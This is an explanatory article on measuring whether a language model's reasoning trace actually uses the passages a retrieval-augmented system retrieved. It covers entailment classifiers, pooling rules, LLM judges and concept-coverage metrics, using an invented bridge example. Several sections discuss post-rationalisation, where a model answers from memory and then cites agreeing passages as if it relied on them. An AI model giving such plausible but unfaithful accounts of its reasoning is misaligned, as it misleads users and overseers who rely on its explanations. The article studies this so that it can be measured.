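# Measuring whether a reasoning trace uses the evidence a language model retrieved, with entailment classification

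## What it means for a reasoning trace to use retrieved evidence

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system answers a question by fetching passages from a document collection and adding them to a language model's input alongside the question. The aim is for the model to answer from the passages and not only from what it learned in training. Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and comparing that reasoning with the passages looks like a convenient way to check whether the model used them. But people mean at least three different things by "using" a passage, and how much the comparison can show depends on which one is meant.

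### From question to answer

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced the term "retrieval-augmented generation" in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. Their system combined a language model with a searchable index of Wikipedia, split into 21 million chunks of 100 words each. They called the model's 400 million parameters its parametric memory, which holds the knowledge it can produce from training alone. When facts change, operators can replace the index without changing the model.

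Current systems follow roughly the same steps. The system turns the user's question into a query, and a retriever scores the stored passages against that query and returns the best few. The system then adds these passages to the prompt. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the default among several ways of getting evidence into a model. The model then writes a reasoning trace, the text it produces as its reasoning before the final answer. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) uses "externalised reasoning" for intermediate steps that an observer can inspect, in contrast to whatever happens in the model's internal states. The final answer often cites the retrieved passages.

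In newer "agentic" systems, the model decides while reasoning whether to search, what to search for and when to stop, so some passages arrive after the trace has begun.

### Why a correct answer settles little

Even when the retriever finds the right passage and the model gives the right answer, the passage may not have contributed to that answer. The model may have already had it in parametric memory.

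Lewis and colleagues found early on that their system could draw on the generator's memory as well as the retrieved documents. On Natural Questions, a benchmark built from real search queries, it was right 11.8% of the time when no retrieved document contained the answer. Some of those answers may still have come partly from the documents, since a document can hold useful clues without containing the answer word for word. They also found the two sources mixing within a single phrase. When the system wrote the book title "The Sun Also Rises", one document strongly influenced the word "Sun", but after the first word of the title no document stood out. Without any documents, the generator completed the title from "The Sun".

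In *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined the same concern in three much larger models. They used three benchmarks of multi-hop questions, which are supposed to require combining facts from several documents, and asked each question once with no documents and once with exactly the right ones. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of correct answers without documents, then with them. The second figure is the first plus the gain they report.

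| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 50.0 → 83.8 | 45.9 → 93.2 | 31.1 → 81.1 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 62.9 → 82.9 | 38.6 → 92.9 | 40.0 → 81.4 |
| QASC | 75.0 → 93.0 | 82.0 → 99.0 | 77.0 → 98.0 |

A RAG system built on any of these models could therefore have a useless retriever and still answer three in four QASC questions correctly. Liu and colleagues expect the problem to grow as old benchmarks enter new training data. Picking questions that the documents cannot answer doesn't help much either. In *DeclineCraft* (2026), a benchmark meant to reward models for declining such questions, the GPT-OSS models answered 19.8% of them correctly without retrieval.

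The right-hand figures in the table are also hard to interpret, because a model can answer from memory even when it has the correct documents. Liu and colleagues rewrote the questions and documents, replacing the real names with unfamiliar ones and keeping the chain of reasoning the same as far as they could. GPT-5's score on HotpotQA without documents fell to 1.4%, as intended, but its score with the correct documents also fell, from 83.8% to 43.2%. The second drop could mean that memory had been helping a great deal even when the documents were there, or that the rewritten questions were harder, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which. *MemoReason* (2026) notes that regenerated passages can differ from the originals in sentence structure, the position of the evidence and the reasoning required.

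Tang and colleagues conclude that crediting retrieval with a correct answer to a given question requires showing that the model could not have answered correctly without the evidence, and that the evidence changed its answer. A wrong answer is also ambiguous by itself, because the retriever may have missed the passage or the model may have ignored it.

### Support, uptake and use

If the answer cannot show whether the model used the retrieved evidence, the trace might. To check, it helps to be precise about the relation between a passage and a sentence. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. The question is "What is the capital of Germany?" and the retriever returns two documents. Document 1 contains the sentence "The capital of Germany is Berlin", and Document 2 contains "Berlin has the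 best night-life".

A statement is grounded if the retrieved passages support it, regardless of why the model wrote it. "Berlin is the capital of Germany" is grounded in document 1, and would be even if the model had picked the city at random. Document 2 mentions Berlin but does not support any claim about capitals, so the statement is not grounded in it.

Uptake means that the trace repeats content from the passage. For example, the trace "Berlin has the best night-life, so Berlin must be the capital" takes up document 2, but that document does not support the trace's conclusion.

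Evidence use is a causal relation. The retrieved passages count as used if the trace or the answer would have been different had the passages been different. For example, if editing document 1 to give Bonn as the capital changes the model's answer to Bonn, then document 1 was affecting the answer.

A trace might read, "Document 1 gives Berlin as the capital of Germany, so the answer is Berlin." The conclusion is grounded, and the trace repeats the content of the document. Two models could both write this trace even if only the first took its answer from document 1. The second model learned the answer in training and attached a passage that agreed, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalisation. It would still have answered Berlin if document 1 had been missing or replaced with the Bonn version, or if it had been given no documents at all. For the second model, grounding and uptake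 hold, but use fails. Because the two traces are identical, reading them cannot show which model used the document.

The causal definition has to specify whether the retrieved passage affects the trace or the answer, because it can change one without changing the other. If document 1 is removed, even the second model will presumably stop writing "Document 1 gives Berlin", though it will still answer Berlin.

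A harder problem is that a model can fall back on memory. Suppose the first model did take "Berlin" from document 1, but would have recalled it had the document been missing. Deleting the document would leave the answer unchanged, so a simple deletion test would wrongly find that the model hadn't used it. On Wallat and colleagues' account, when someone alters the relevant information in a faithfully cited document, the model should either produce a different statement or arrive at the same one by another route, such as its own memory. They did not test that condition, because detecting a change of route requires seeing the model's internal workings in a way they think current techniques don't allow. An answer that changes with the passage, beyond the usual variation between runs, is therefore good evidence that the model used the passage, while an unchanged answer is weaker evidence that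 it didn't.

A model that misreads a passage, or follows a false one, has still used it. Wallat and colleagues therefore require more than causation before they call a citation faithful: the cited document must be among those retrieved, support the claim, and have a causal effect on it.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

The term "faithful" comes from earlier work on explaining model behavior. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish a plausible explanation, which people find convincing, from a faithful one, which reflects how the model reached its output. They give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst kind to give that judge.

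Jacovi and Goldberg argue against having people rate explanations for faithfulness, because anyone who could judge it would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Showing that people make better decisions with an explanation does not establish that it is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would come to trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decided.

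A reasoning trace differs somewhat from the explanations Jacovi and Goldberg had in mind, because the model writes it before the answer and conditions the answer on it. The trace can therefore be part of the model's working as well as a report of it. Nwadike and colleagues emphasize that written steps let a model store partial results and build on them. But the model may not have used the trace this way in a particular case. Checking that the passages support the trace is worthwhile because it catches invented content, but it doesn't answer Jacovi and Goldberg's question of whether an explanation reflects how the model reached its answer.

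Much of the literature on RAG uses "faithful" to describe grounding rather than the model's reliance on evidence. Wallat and colleagues note that earlier work defines "answer faithfulness" as the extent to which a cited document supports a statement. Jain and Vedam (2026), in *CUE-R*, describe research on "trace faithfulness" as examining whether visible reasoning appears grounded or valid. Their own "grounding faithfulness" score, which they acknowledge is a proxy, measures the overlap between the passages a model reports using and the passages the benchmark lists as supporting the answer. Readers therefore need to know what the researchers computed before they can interpret a claim that a model's traces are 90% faithful as evidence of what the model relied on.

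Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against expecting a strictly faithful explanation, which they call a "unicorn". They would rather ask how faithful a method is, for which tasks and on which inputs. For traces, that means asking how often the passages make a difference and on what sort of question, which is more promising than asking simply whether models use their evidence.

### Who needs to know, and three ways to find out

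Suppose a clinician asks a RAG system how often to give a drug and gets an answer that cites the current guideline. She opens the guideline and finds the same interval. She seems to need nothing more to treat this one patient, because the guideline supports the answer however the model reached it.

She cares whether the model used the evidence because she does not check every answer. If the model answers from memory and then cites guidelines that agree with it, its answer may stay the same when the guideline changes. Wallat and colleagues make a related argument about medicine and law, where documents are complex and a quick fact check may not be enough. They argue that if users knew the model had used the documents it cited, they could judge the answer by the credibility of those sources. Engineers want to know too, because it would help them decide whether to repair the retriever or the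 model when an answer is wrong.

Researchers differ over what to measure. Some check whether the evidence supports each statement in the trace, often with a classifier that labels a passage as entailing the statement, contradicting it, or neutral to it. Others count how many of the facts and terms in the passages reappear in the trace. Still others hold that the only real test is to remove or edit a passage and run the model again to see whether the trace or the answer changes.

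A single measurement can combine support and content by first labeling the passages and then checking the trace for concepts from the entailing passages. It needs only one run of the model, so it takes little compute. It would also give the two Berlin models the same score.

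## Labelling passages as entailing, neutral or contradicting

The first half of that measurement is labeling each passage against a claim, which researchers call entailment classification or natural language inference (NLI). The passage is the premise and the claim is the hypothesis. *Improve Dense Passage Retrieval with Entailment Tuning* (Dai, Liu and Xiong, 2024) defines the three labels. A premise entails a hypothesis if a reader can infer the hypothesis from it. It contradicts the hypothesis if the hypothesis must be false whenever the premise is true. It is neutral if the hypothesis doesn't follow from it, even when the two share a topic and many words.

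Entailment depends on the order of the two texts. "The bridge closed in March 2019" entails "The bridge closed in 2019", but the second sentence does not entail the first.

### From three scores to a label

The classifier takes the premise and hypothesis as one input and computes a score for each label. The softmax function then converts the scores into three positive numbers that add up to 1 by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all three. The simplest rule is to choose the label with the largest number. A stricter rule also requires that number to reach a threshold, such as 0.8, and otherwise assigns neutral.

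Schuster, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Stretching Sentence-pair NLI Models to Reason over Long Documents and Clusters*, warn against treating these numbers as probabilities, though they are usually called that. An entailment score of 0.9 does not mean the classifier is right nine times out of ten, especially on text unlike its training data. It is therefore safer to choose a threshold using hand-labeled examples from the documents being studied.

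Much of the training data comes from three datasets. SNLI (2015) and MNLI (2018) supply about 550,000 and 393,000 training pairs, most with a sentence or two on each side. FEVER (2018) applied the same idea to fact-checking, with claims labelled "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information" based on Wikipedia. Schuster and colleagues treat fact-checking and NLI as one task because their labels correspond.

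Many current systems use a version of DeBERTa, a language model that processes text but does not generate it. They use it as a cross-encoder, which takes the passage and the claim together and can relate any word in one to any word in the other. *ClimateCheck 2026* (2026) describes training a DeBERTa classifier for a shared task on climate claims, using 488,018 examples from five fact-checking datasets, including FEVER.

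The main alternative is to prompt a general-purpose language model to act as a judge. Lakshmi Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Naren Kumar (2026), in *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs*, prompted their judge models to use only the supplied evidence, pay attention to numbers, units and qualifiers, and return one of three verdicts.

### One claim and five passages

The following example and its scores are invented. The claim is "The Harlow bridge was closed in 2019 because its cables had corroded." The retriever returned five passages, and the classifier scored each one separately.

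| | Passage | Entail | Neutral | Contradict | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The county closed the Harlow bridge in March 2019 because corrosion had weakened its main cables. | 0.91 | 0.07 | 0.02 | Entailing |
| 2 | Engineers shut the crossing at Harlow in 2019 after finding rust in its cables. | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.04 | Entailing |
| 3 | A 2017 inspection of the Harlow bridge recorded corrosion in two of its cables. | 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.03 | Neutral |
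| 4 | The Harlow ferry runs every twenty minutes between April and October. | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.03 | Neutral |
| 5 | The Harlow bridge closed in 2019 only because a lorry had struck its deck. | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.81 | Contradicting |

Each label in the last column is the class with the largest score. With a threshold of 0.8, passage 2 would become neutral, and any later comparison with the trace would leave out its concepts.

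Researchers often pool the scores into a single number for the whole set. Here the maximum entailment score is 0.91, which looks like strong support, while the mean is 1.80 divided by 5, or 0.36, which looks like weak support. Neither score shows that passage 5 contradicts the claim. If the retriever had returned a second copy of the ferry timetable instead of passage 5, the maximum would still be 0.91 and the mean would still round to 0.36.

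Pooling the contradiction scores as well helps, but the verdict then depends on the rule.

| Pooling rule | Result for the bridge | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Average each label's scores and take the largest | 0.36 entail, 0.45 neutral, 0.19 contradict | Neutral |
| Compare the highest entailment and contradiction scores | 0.91 against 0.81 | Supported |
| Divide total entailment by total entailment plus contradiction | 1.80 / 2.73 = 0.66 | Supported |
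| Let any contradiction decide | Passage 5 contradicts | Contradicted |
| Use a separate label for conflicting evidence | Passages 1 and 2 against passage 5 | Ambiguous |

Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues compared three rules on 166 scientific claims. They got the best results from the ratio in the third row, after weighting each sentence by its relevance to the claim. They left out neutral scores so that four unrelated sentences could not outweigh one decisive sentence.

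The rule that any contradiction decides the overall label comes from a baseline in *Extractive Fact Decomposition for Interpretable Natural Language Inference in one Forward Pass* (Popovič and Färber, 2025). The baseline applies it within a single premise, which makes sense because a text seldom supports and denies the same claim. The rule is riskier across passages from different sources, since one outdated page could override four good ones. *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) uses the "ambiguous" label because medical studies and guidelines often disagree.

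Another option is to run the classifier a second time. Schuster and colleagues join the most entailing and most contradicting sentences into one new premise, so that the classifier can compare them directly. They tested this on legal contracts with a classifier that had seen no contracts in training. The average of its F1 scores for entailment and contradiction rose from 0.42 to 0.53. (F1 is high only when a system finds most of the true cases and raises few false alarms.)

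To compare the passages with a trace, we need to know which ones entail the claim. That requires a separate label for each passage, so there is little reason to pool them first.

### Choosing the claim and the unit of text

The labels in the example are for a claim about corroded cables. If this claim is the benchmark's reference answer, or gold answer, but the model answers that a lorry caused the closure, then labelling the passages against the model's answer makes passage 5 entailing and passages 1 and 2 contradicting. These labels show whether the model's answer is grounded. Labels for the gold answer show whether the retriever found support for the right answer, and they stay the same whatever the model writes.

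Testing a single step of the trace gives another set of labels. Passages 1, 2 and 5 all entail the step "The bridge closed in 2019", even though they give conflicting reasons for the closure.

Dai and colleagues need a claim before the question is answered, so they convert the question into a statement that an answer exists, such as "There exists a known time when ...". Any passage that contains the answer must entail this statement, but a passage can entail it without containing the answer. For the bridge, the statement would be that there is a known reason for the closure, which passages 1 and 5 would both entail.

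Long claims are often easier to check in parts. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) counts a claim as supported only if all its subclaims are supported. This works well when the parts are independent, but it can lose the connection between them. If a system splits the bridge claim into "The bridge closed in 2019" and "Its cables had corroded", passage 5 entails the first part and passage 3 entails the second, so the claim would count as supported. But the split drops the word "because", so the check misses that passage 5 contradicts the original claim.

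The length of the premise also matters. *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification* (2026) notes that NLI models typically learn from single-sentence premises, while retrieved passages are often much longer. Schuster and colleagues tested their classifier on short claims paired with documents of more than 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). Its F1 was 0.21 on whole documents and 0.41 when they scored each sentence separately and kept the strongest scores. The ClimateCheck classifier accepted at most 320 tokens, so a longer passage would have to be truncated or split.

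Splitting a passage can separate facts that support a claim only when combined. Huang and colleagues give the example of a claim that elderly patients need a lower dose of a drug. One passage links age to declining liver function, and another links declining liver function to a lower dose. A classifier that reads them separately can correctly label each one neutral, which makes the claim appear unsupported. Joining the passages into one premise solves this, but the entailment label then applies to the pair, and it's unclear how to label each passage.

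### Mapping support and contradiction with eTracer

In *ETRACER*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to keep the detail of sentence-level labels without isolating the sentences from each other. Their system, eTracer, compares every sentence of a response with every sentence of the source documents and scores each pair +1 for support, −1 for contradiction or 0 for irrelevance. The scores form a grid with one row per response sentence and one column per source sentence. For the bridge claim, the row would be +1, +1, 0, 0, −1.

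The training and test data came from 700 human-written answers in an existing question-answering dataset, covering seven subjects including medicine and finance. Two annotators marked the supporting and contradicting sentences in the cited documents, and a third settled disagreements. The annotators found 4,565 supporting pairs but only 94 contradicting ones, so other annotators wrote contradictions and added them to the documents. Of the added contradictions, 1,205 were explicit, such as a negation or a changed fact, and 2,041 required some inference to spot.

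eTracer processes the whole response and all the source sentences in one pass. To see whether this helped, Chu and colleagues trained a second model with the same architecture and data that saw only one pair of sentences at a time. They also tested DeBERTa and two large language models. The scores below are F1 out of 100.

| System | Support | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, trained on MNLI only | 45.3 | 59.7 |
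| DeBERTa, also trained on this benchmark | 72.6 | 75.3 |
| Matched model, one pair at a time | 72.3 | 70.0 |
| GPT-4o, with seven examples | 78.1 | 74.5 |
| Qwen3-235B, with seven examples | 78.1 | 85.6 |
| eTracer | 75.6 | 89.2 |

Seeing everything at once made little difference for support but a large one for contradiction. The gain from training DeBERTa on the benchmark is also striking, because many people would first try an off-the-shelf MNLI classifier, which found only about a third of the supporting pairs.

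Most of the contradictions in the test were artificial, which could have inflated eTracer's score. Shuffling the source sentences cut its contradiction score to 70.4, about the same as the matched model's. Chu and colleagues take this as evidence that eTracer relies on relations between sentences. But the annotators had put each invented contradiction in a separate new document, so eTracer may also have learned features of those documents' layout. Its results on natural contradictions are somewhat reassuring, since it identified 18 of the 24 in the test set and the matched model identified 1, but 24 cases is a small sample.

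Chu and colleagues also ran a study in which 30 people decided whether each sentence of a response was safe to cite as written. For sentences that some of the evidence contradicted, participants were right 27.9% of the time when they had only the documents. Highlighting only the supporting sentences did not help (23.4%), while highlighting both supporting and contradicting sentences raised the figure to 51.9%. The highlights came from the human annotations, so the study tested the value of correct labels, not eTracer's own output. The results still suggest that reporting only entailing passages could mislead readers.

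None of this involved reasoning traces. A trace contains plans, guesses and abandoned ideas as well as claims, so anyone using eTracer on one would first have to decide which sentences to test.

### Trained classifiers against language-model judges

Qwen3-235B's scores suggest that a prompted model can match a small specialized one without special training. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein, 2026), the broadest recent comparison, tested how well eight automatic scorers separated statements that people had marked as supported by the evidence from those marked as unsupported. It used AUROC, the chance that a scorer ranks a random supported statement above a random unsupported one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

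The table shows four of the scorers. Two are NLI classifiers, one trained on MNLI and the other on data that includes FEVER. MiniCheck is built to check claims against documents, and BERTScore measures similarity in meaning but not entailment.

| Dataset | MNLI classifier | FEVER classifier | MiniCheck | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttributedQA (short claims) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
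| LFQA (long answers, long evidence) | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| HAGRID (long answers, short evidence) | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| ExpertQA (expert questions) | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| VitaminC (short edited claims) | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.60 |

The MNLI classifier is the best scorer on AttributedQA but performs close to chance on LFQA. The length of LFQA passages, which run to about 320 words, may contribute, but doubling the classifier's input limit did not help. When Ding and colleagues compared evidence of similar length, the classifier still scored 0.93 on AttributedQA and 0.60 on ExpertQA. They could not isolate the cause, and they recommend testing any scorer on hand-labeled examples from the dataset where it will be used.

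They also tested Claude Opus 4.8 as a judge on four datasets, including LFQA and ExpertQA. It scored between 0.73 and 0.92, so it avoided the worst failures, but it cost roughly 100 times as much and returned no usable score for 15% of the items.

Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues found a much larger gap, but at least part of it comes from the rule they used to pool the DeBERTa classifier's scores. They compared DeBERTa with three small open models, used as judges, on 2,035 scientific and clinical claims. The average F1 across the three labels was 0.32 for DeBERTa and between 0.64 and 0.79 for the judges. The correct label for half of the claims was "not enough evidence", but the pooling rule let DeBERTa return that label only when entailment made up between 48% and 52% of the combined entailment and contradiction scores. They had chosen the rule using only claims that were either supported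 or contradicted, so that test didn't penalize it for almost never answering "not enough evidence".

Small classifiers can do well when their training fits the task. Abbes, Prato and colleagues (2025), in *Small Encoders Can Rival Large Decoders in Detecting Groundedness*, report accuracy comparable to GPT-4o's from much faster models, though their task was to decide whether a document could answer a question. An LLM judge is probably worth the cost for a few hundred traces, but a classifier trained on similar documents is more practical for millions of passage–claim pairs. The output of either method needs to be checked against human labels.

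### Where the labels go wrong

Numbers and dates often cause trouble, because two texts can be almost identical and still disagree. Popovič and Färber give the example of a claim that a company acquired the *Ottawa Sun* newspaper in the late nineties, when the source says 1988. Labelling this pair correctly requires working out that 1988 falls outside the late nineties, since no word like "not" signals the conflict.

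Training on near-identical pairs with opposite labels helps a classifier detect small factual changes. Schuster and colleagues made such changes to sentences in English Wikipedia articles, then used articles in other languages to find the altered sentences. A classifier trained on five datasets, including the VitaminC collection of near-identical pairs, ranked the altered sentence first 68% of the time. When VitaminC and FEVER were left out of its training, it did so 39% of the time.

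The neutral label covers too much. In the bridge example, passage 3 reports corrosion in the same bridge's cables two years before the closure, while passage 4 is a ferry timetable. Both are neutral, but a good reasoner might well mention passage 3 and would have no reason to mention passage 4. Dai and colleagues separated on-topic neutral passages from irrelevant ones and found that retrievers easily identified irrelevant passages but struggled to tell neutral from entailing ones. Neutral passages in a real system will therefore often resemble passage 3. A finer scale can help, and *NLPCC 2026 Task 10* (2026) describes a shared task with four graded relations between a citation and its source.

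People also disagree about what counts as support, though Chu and colleagues' annotators agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.87 on which sentences were evidence and 0.92 on whether the evidence supported or contradicted the response. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect. Ding and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 label 160 items. The two models agreed well with each other, at 0.83, but only moderately with the human labels, at about 0.47. Agreement between two models may therefore mostly show that they share the same labelling tendencies.

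### Failures in checking medical claims

Most of these problems occur together in specialist text. *Faithful by Design* (2026), a study of clinical trial summaries, found a correlation of only 0.30 between average entailment scores and human ratings of faithfulness, in the sense of grounding. Huang and colleagues looked more closely at why medical checking fails.

The study used 540 medical questions with answers written by language models. Clinicians had already marked the factual errors in these answers. Its system split each answer into claims and retrieved ten passages per claim from a collection of 30.3 million. A language model then labeled each claim as supported, refuted, ambiguous or lacking evidence. For the detailed analysis, five clinicians rechecked the 225 sentences that the original annotators had marked as wrong, and kept 86 as errors.

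With the best retriever and GPT-5.4 as the judge, the system refuted at least one claim in only 25.6% of those 86 sentences. Treating every label except "supported" as an error flagged 55.8% of them, but more than half of all the sentences flagged this way were correct. On SciFact, a benchmark of scientific claims written from research abstracts, the same system refuted 81.4% of the false claims. Raising GPT-5.4's reasoning effort used about eight times as many tokens and caught no more errors.

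Much of the trouble came from retrieval. Huang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 rate 200 passages from each of four retrievers, after checking a sample of its ratings against human ones. Only 14.5% of the best retriever's passages met all five criteria, which included trustworthiness and whether the passage addressed the claim directly. Only 27% matched the claim's scope exactly, meaning they covered the same condition and group of patients. Doses were also hard to compare. A claim might give 400 mg of ibuprofen for an adult while the passage gives 5–10 mg per kilogram of body weight, so comparing them requires assuming a weight for the patient.

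The judges also made mistakes with the passages they had. GPT-5.4's most common mistake was inferential overreach, such as treating evidence that did not contradict a claim as refuting it. This appeared in 6.4% of its explanations and in 22.1% of those from Gemma 3, a smaller open model. Of the six judges, Mistral Small 3 caught the largest share of errors (34.9%) but had the lowest share of fully sound explanations (64%). Huang and colleagues attribute its success mostly to lucky guesses.

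These results are strong evidence against automated fact-checking, but weaker evidence against entailment labels. If none of the ten passages contradicts a false claim, the system misses the error even though "neutral" is the correct label for all ten. The figures on misread passages and overreach are more relevant than the 25.6% for measuring whether a trace is grounded in what the model retrieved.

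The human labels are also somewhat uncertain. The clinicians who rechecked the 225 sentences could see the six judges' votes and explanations, which may have influenced some of their decisions to drop an error.

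## Comparing the labels with the concepts in the trace

Once each passage has a label, the researcher checks how much of its content appears in the reasoning trace. To do this, they reduce the passages and the trace to sets of concepts, meaning the entities, terms, rules and facts that a reader could recognise in both. A trace includes the supporting evidence if it repeats most of the concepts in the entailing passages, and any missing concepts show which evidence it left out.

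No published study appears to run this whole comparison on reasoning traces, though researchers have tested its parts separately. In *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts*, for example, Deka and Singh (2026) had language models check biomedical claims and write out the evidence for each verdict. Deka and Singh compared this written evidence, rather than a reasoning trace, with reference evidence. They treated the overlap as only a secondary check because fluent evidence can still omit uncertainty or present an association as a cause.

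### Turning passages and traces into concepts

In medicine, researchers can use an entity linker such as cTAKES, which finds clinical terms in free text and maps each one to a numbered entry in the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), a large collection of medical vocabularies. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" map to the same entry, so a passage that uses one term will match a trace that uses the other. In *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) used cTAKES to compare patients' records with the reasoning that models wrote about them.

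A linker recognises only what is in its vocabulary, so it doesn't help with bridges or theorems. *Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox* (2026) instead uses a language model to list the concepts that a trace explicitly applies and match them against a list that experts wrote. It does this for DeR², a benchmark of questions from recent theoretical papers.

This is more flexible than a linker, but the model may list concepts that the text doesn't contain. *MedicalBench* (2026) tests models for this mistake by asking whether a patient's note documents a given concept. It also checks whether the model can find the sentences that experts marked as evidence. Asking for a supporting sentence with every concept would be sensible in other fields too, because a person could then check a sample quickly.

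The next step is to remove the concepts that already appear in the question. A trace usually restates the question, and a retriever picks passages partly because they resemble the question, so its concepts would appear in both the trace and the passages even if the model ignored the passages. *Are We Done with UMLS Injection into Language Models for Medical Question Answering?* (2026) makes a related point about systems that add UMLS knowledge to a prompt. It argues that researchers should judge the added knowledge by whether it supports choosing the right answer, not just by how much of the question it covers.

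Multiple-choice questions need some care here. If the options count as part of the question, removing their concepts also removes the answer.

### Coverage and the evidence gap

Let *E*, *N* and *C* be the sets of concepts in the entailing, neutral and contradicting passages, and let *T* be the set of concepts in the trace. Vertical bars around a set denote the number of concepts in it.

- Coverage of the entailing passages = |*E* ∩ *T*| / |*E*|
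- Evidence gap = 1 − coverage of the entailing passages
- Share of the trace found in no passage = |*T* outside *E*, *N* and *C*| / |*T*|

Coverage of the neutral and contradicting passages works the same way, with *N* or *C* in place of *E*.

For the bridge example, suppose the question is "Why did the Harlow bridge close in 2019?" and each of the five passages runs on for another sentence or two. The model writes this trace:

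> The Harlow bridge closed in 2019. It has steel towers and fresh paint, it was inspected in 2017, and a ferry runs nearby. Given its age, heavy traffic, sea air and poor maintenance, metal fatigue is possible, but the cables had probably corroded.

Removing the question's concepts (the Harlow bridge, the closure and 2019) leaves 12 concepts in the trace.

| Passages | Concepts in the passages | Also in the trace | Coverage |
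|---|---|---|---|
| Entailing (1 and 2) | corrosion, cables, loss of strength, county, March, detour, engineers, repair bill | corrosion, cables | 2/8 = 0.25 |
| Neutral (3 and 4) | inspection, 2017, steel towers, fresh paint, ferry, twenty-minute service, April, October, fares, jetty | inspection, 2017, steel towers, fresh paint, ferry | 5/10 = 0.50 |
| Contradicting (5) | lorry, deck, collision, driver | none | 0/4 = 0 |

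The evidence gap is 0.75. The remaining five of the trace's 12 concepts (age, heavy traffic, sea air, poor maintenance and metal fatigue), or 0.42, appear in no passage. If the question's three concepts had not been removed, coverage of the entailing passages would have been 5/11, or 0.45, even though the trace would have contained no more evidence.

The labels make this comparison more informative than a simple overlap score. The trace repeats 7 of the 22 concepts in the passages, or 0.32, but that figure doesn't show that five of the seven came from neutral passages. A developer could also read the list of missing concepts to see which evidence the trace left out. Because the comparison needs only the text, it works on saved transcripts and on commercial models whose internals are private.

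The numbers depend on some small choices. Passage 3 also mentions corroded cables, but the table counts concepts shared between sets only under the entailing passages. Dropping the shared concepts would leave six entailing concepts, none of them in the trace, and give a gap of 1. Using the stricter 0.8 threshold would make passage 2 neutral, which would remove the engineers and the repair bill from the entailing set and give a gap of 0.67.

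A more serious problem is that this trace has a gap of 0.75 even though it gives the right cause. Most of what it left out, such as the county and the detour, doesn't help explain the closure, so a good trace may omit it. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) found that a short text stating the needed facts could replace a model's full trace with little or no loss of accuracy. A large gap is therefore a reason to look at the missing concepts, only some of which will matter.

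One solution is to count only the concepts that the answer requires. If those are corrosion and cables, the gap for the Harlow trace is 0. The experts who wrote the DeR² questions listed the required concepts, but such lists are expensive. The project paid 2,500 RMB per question.

Concept matching also ignores how the concepts relate. If the trace had ended "the cables had not corroded", its coverage would still be 0.25. *Linguistic Features for Interpretable Textual Entailment* (2026) notes that equivalent concepts in two texts do not guarantee entailment, and that a pair of opposite concepts rules it out. The same problem affects the contradicting passages, because a trace could mention the lorry either to blame it for the closure or to dismiss it as the cause.

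*Med-R$^3$* (2025) keeps some of this information by counting triplets, which join two entities with a relation, such as "corrosion – caused – closure". During training, it rewards a medical model for the share of retrieved triplets that appear in its reasoning. Triplets would catch the reversed conclusion about the cables if the extractor handles negation. But this reward could also train a model to repeat evidence it doesn't need.

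### Concept overlap in clinical records

If uptake matters, answers should tend to be better when their traces have higher coverage. Wu and colleagues looked for this pattern in a study of 95 language models and 87 clinical tasks. They asked each model for an answer alone and then for step-by-step reasoning followed by an answer. Of the 95 models, 82 did worse when they reasoned first.

To find out why, the researchers extracted concepts from the clinical text and the trace, and calculated two scores. Alignment-Coverage is the share of the input's concepts that appear in the trace. Alignment-Overlap is the number of shared concepts divided by the number that appear in either text, so it falls when the trace adds concepts that are not in the input. For the bridge, with all five passages combined, Alignment-Coverage would be 7/22, or 0.32, and Alignment-Overlap would be 7/27, or 0.26.

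For each model and task, Wu and colleagues sorted the cases into ten groups by alignment. Groups with higher scores on either measure had better answers, and reasoning worsened their answers less. They suggest that reasoning is reliable only when it stays close to the clinical concepts in the input.

But answers without reasoning also improved as alignment rose. They had no trace, so a better trace cannot explain the improvement. Some of the cases must have been easier. A short, clear record, for example, has fewer concepts to cover and may also be easier to interpret. The shrinking penalty is better evidence that alignment helps, because it compares two answers to the same case. Still, nobody changed a trace's alignment to see whether the answer improved.

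This study also did not involve retrieval. Its input was a record or query that the task was about, whereas retrieved passages may be irrelevant, and high coverage of an irrelevant passage would not be a good sign.

The study also shows that results can look different when only important omissions count. Wu and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 model check traces from three tasks based on hospital records for omitted facts that were task-relevant or clinically important. It found such omissions in 1.7% of GPT-4o's traces and 87.8% of traces from Me-LLaMA, a medical model. In a sample that a clinician reviewed, about 98% of the omissions that o3 flagged were real, though that figure doesn't measure how many o3 missed.

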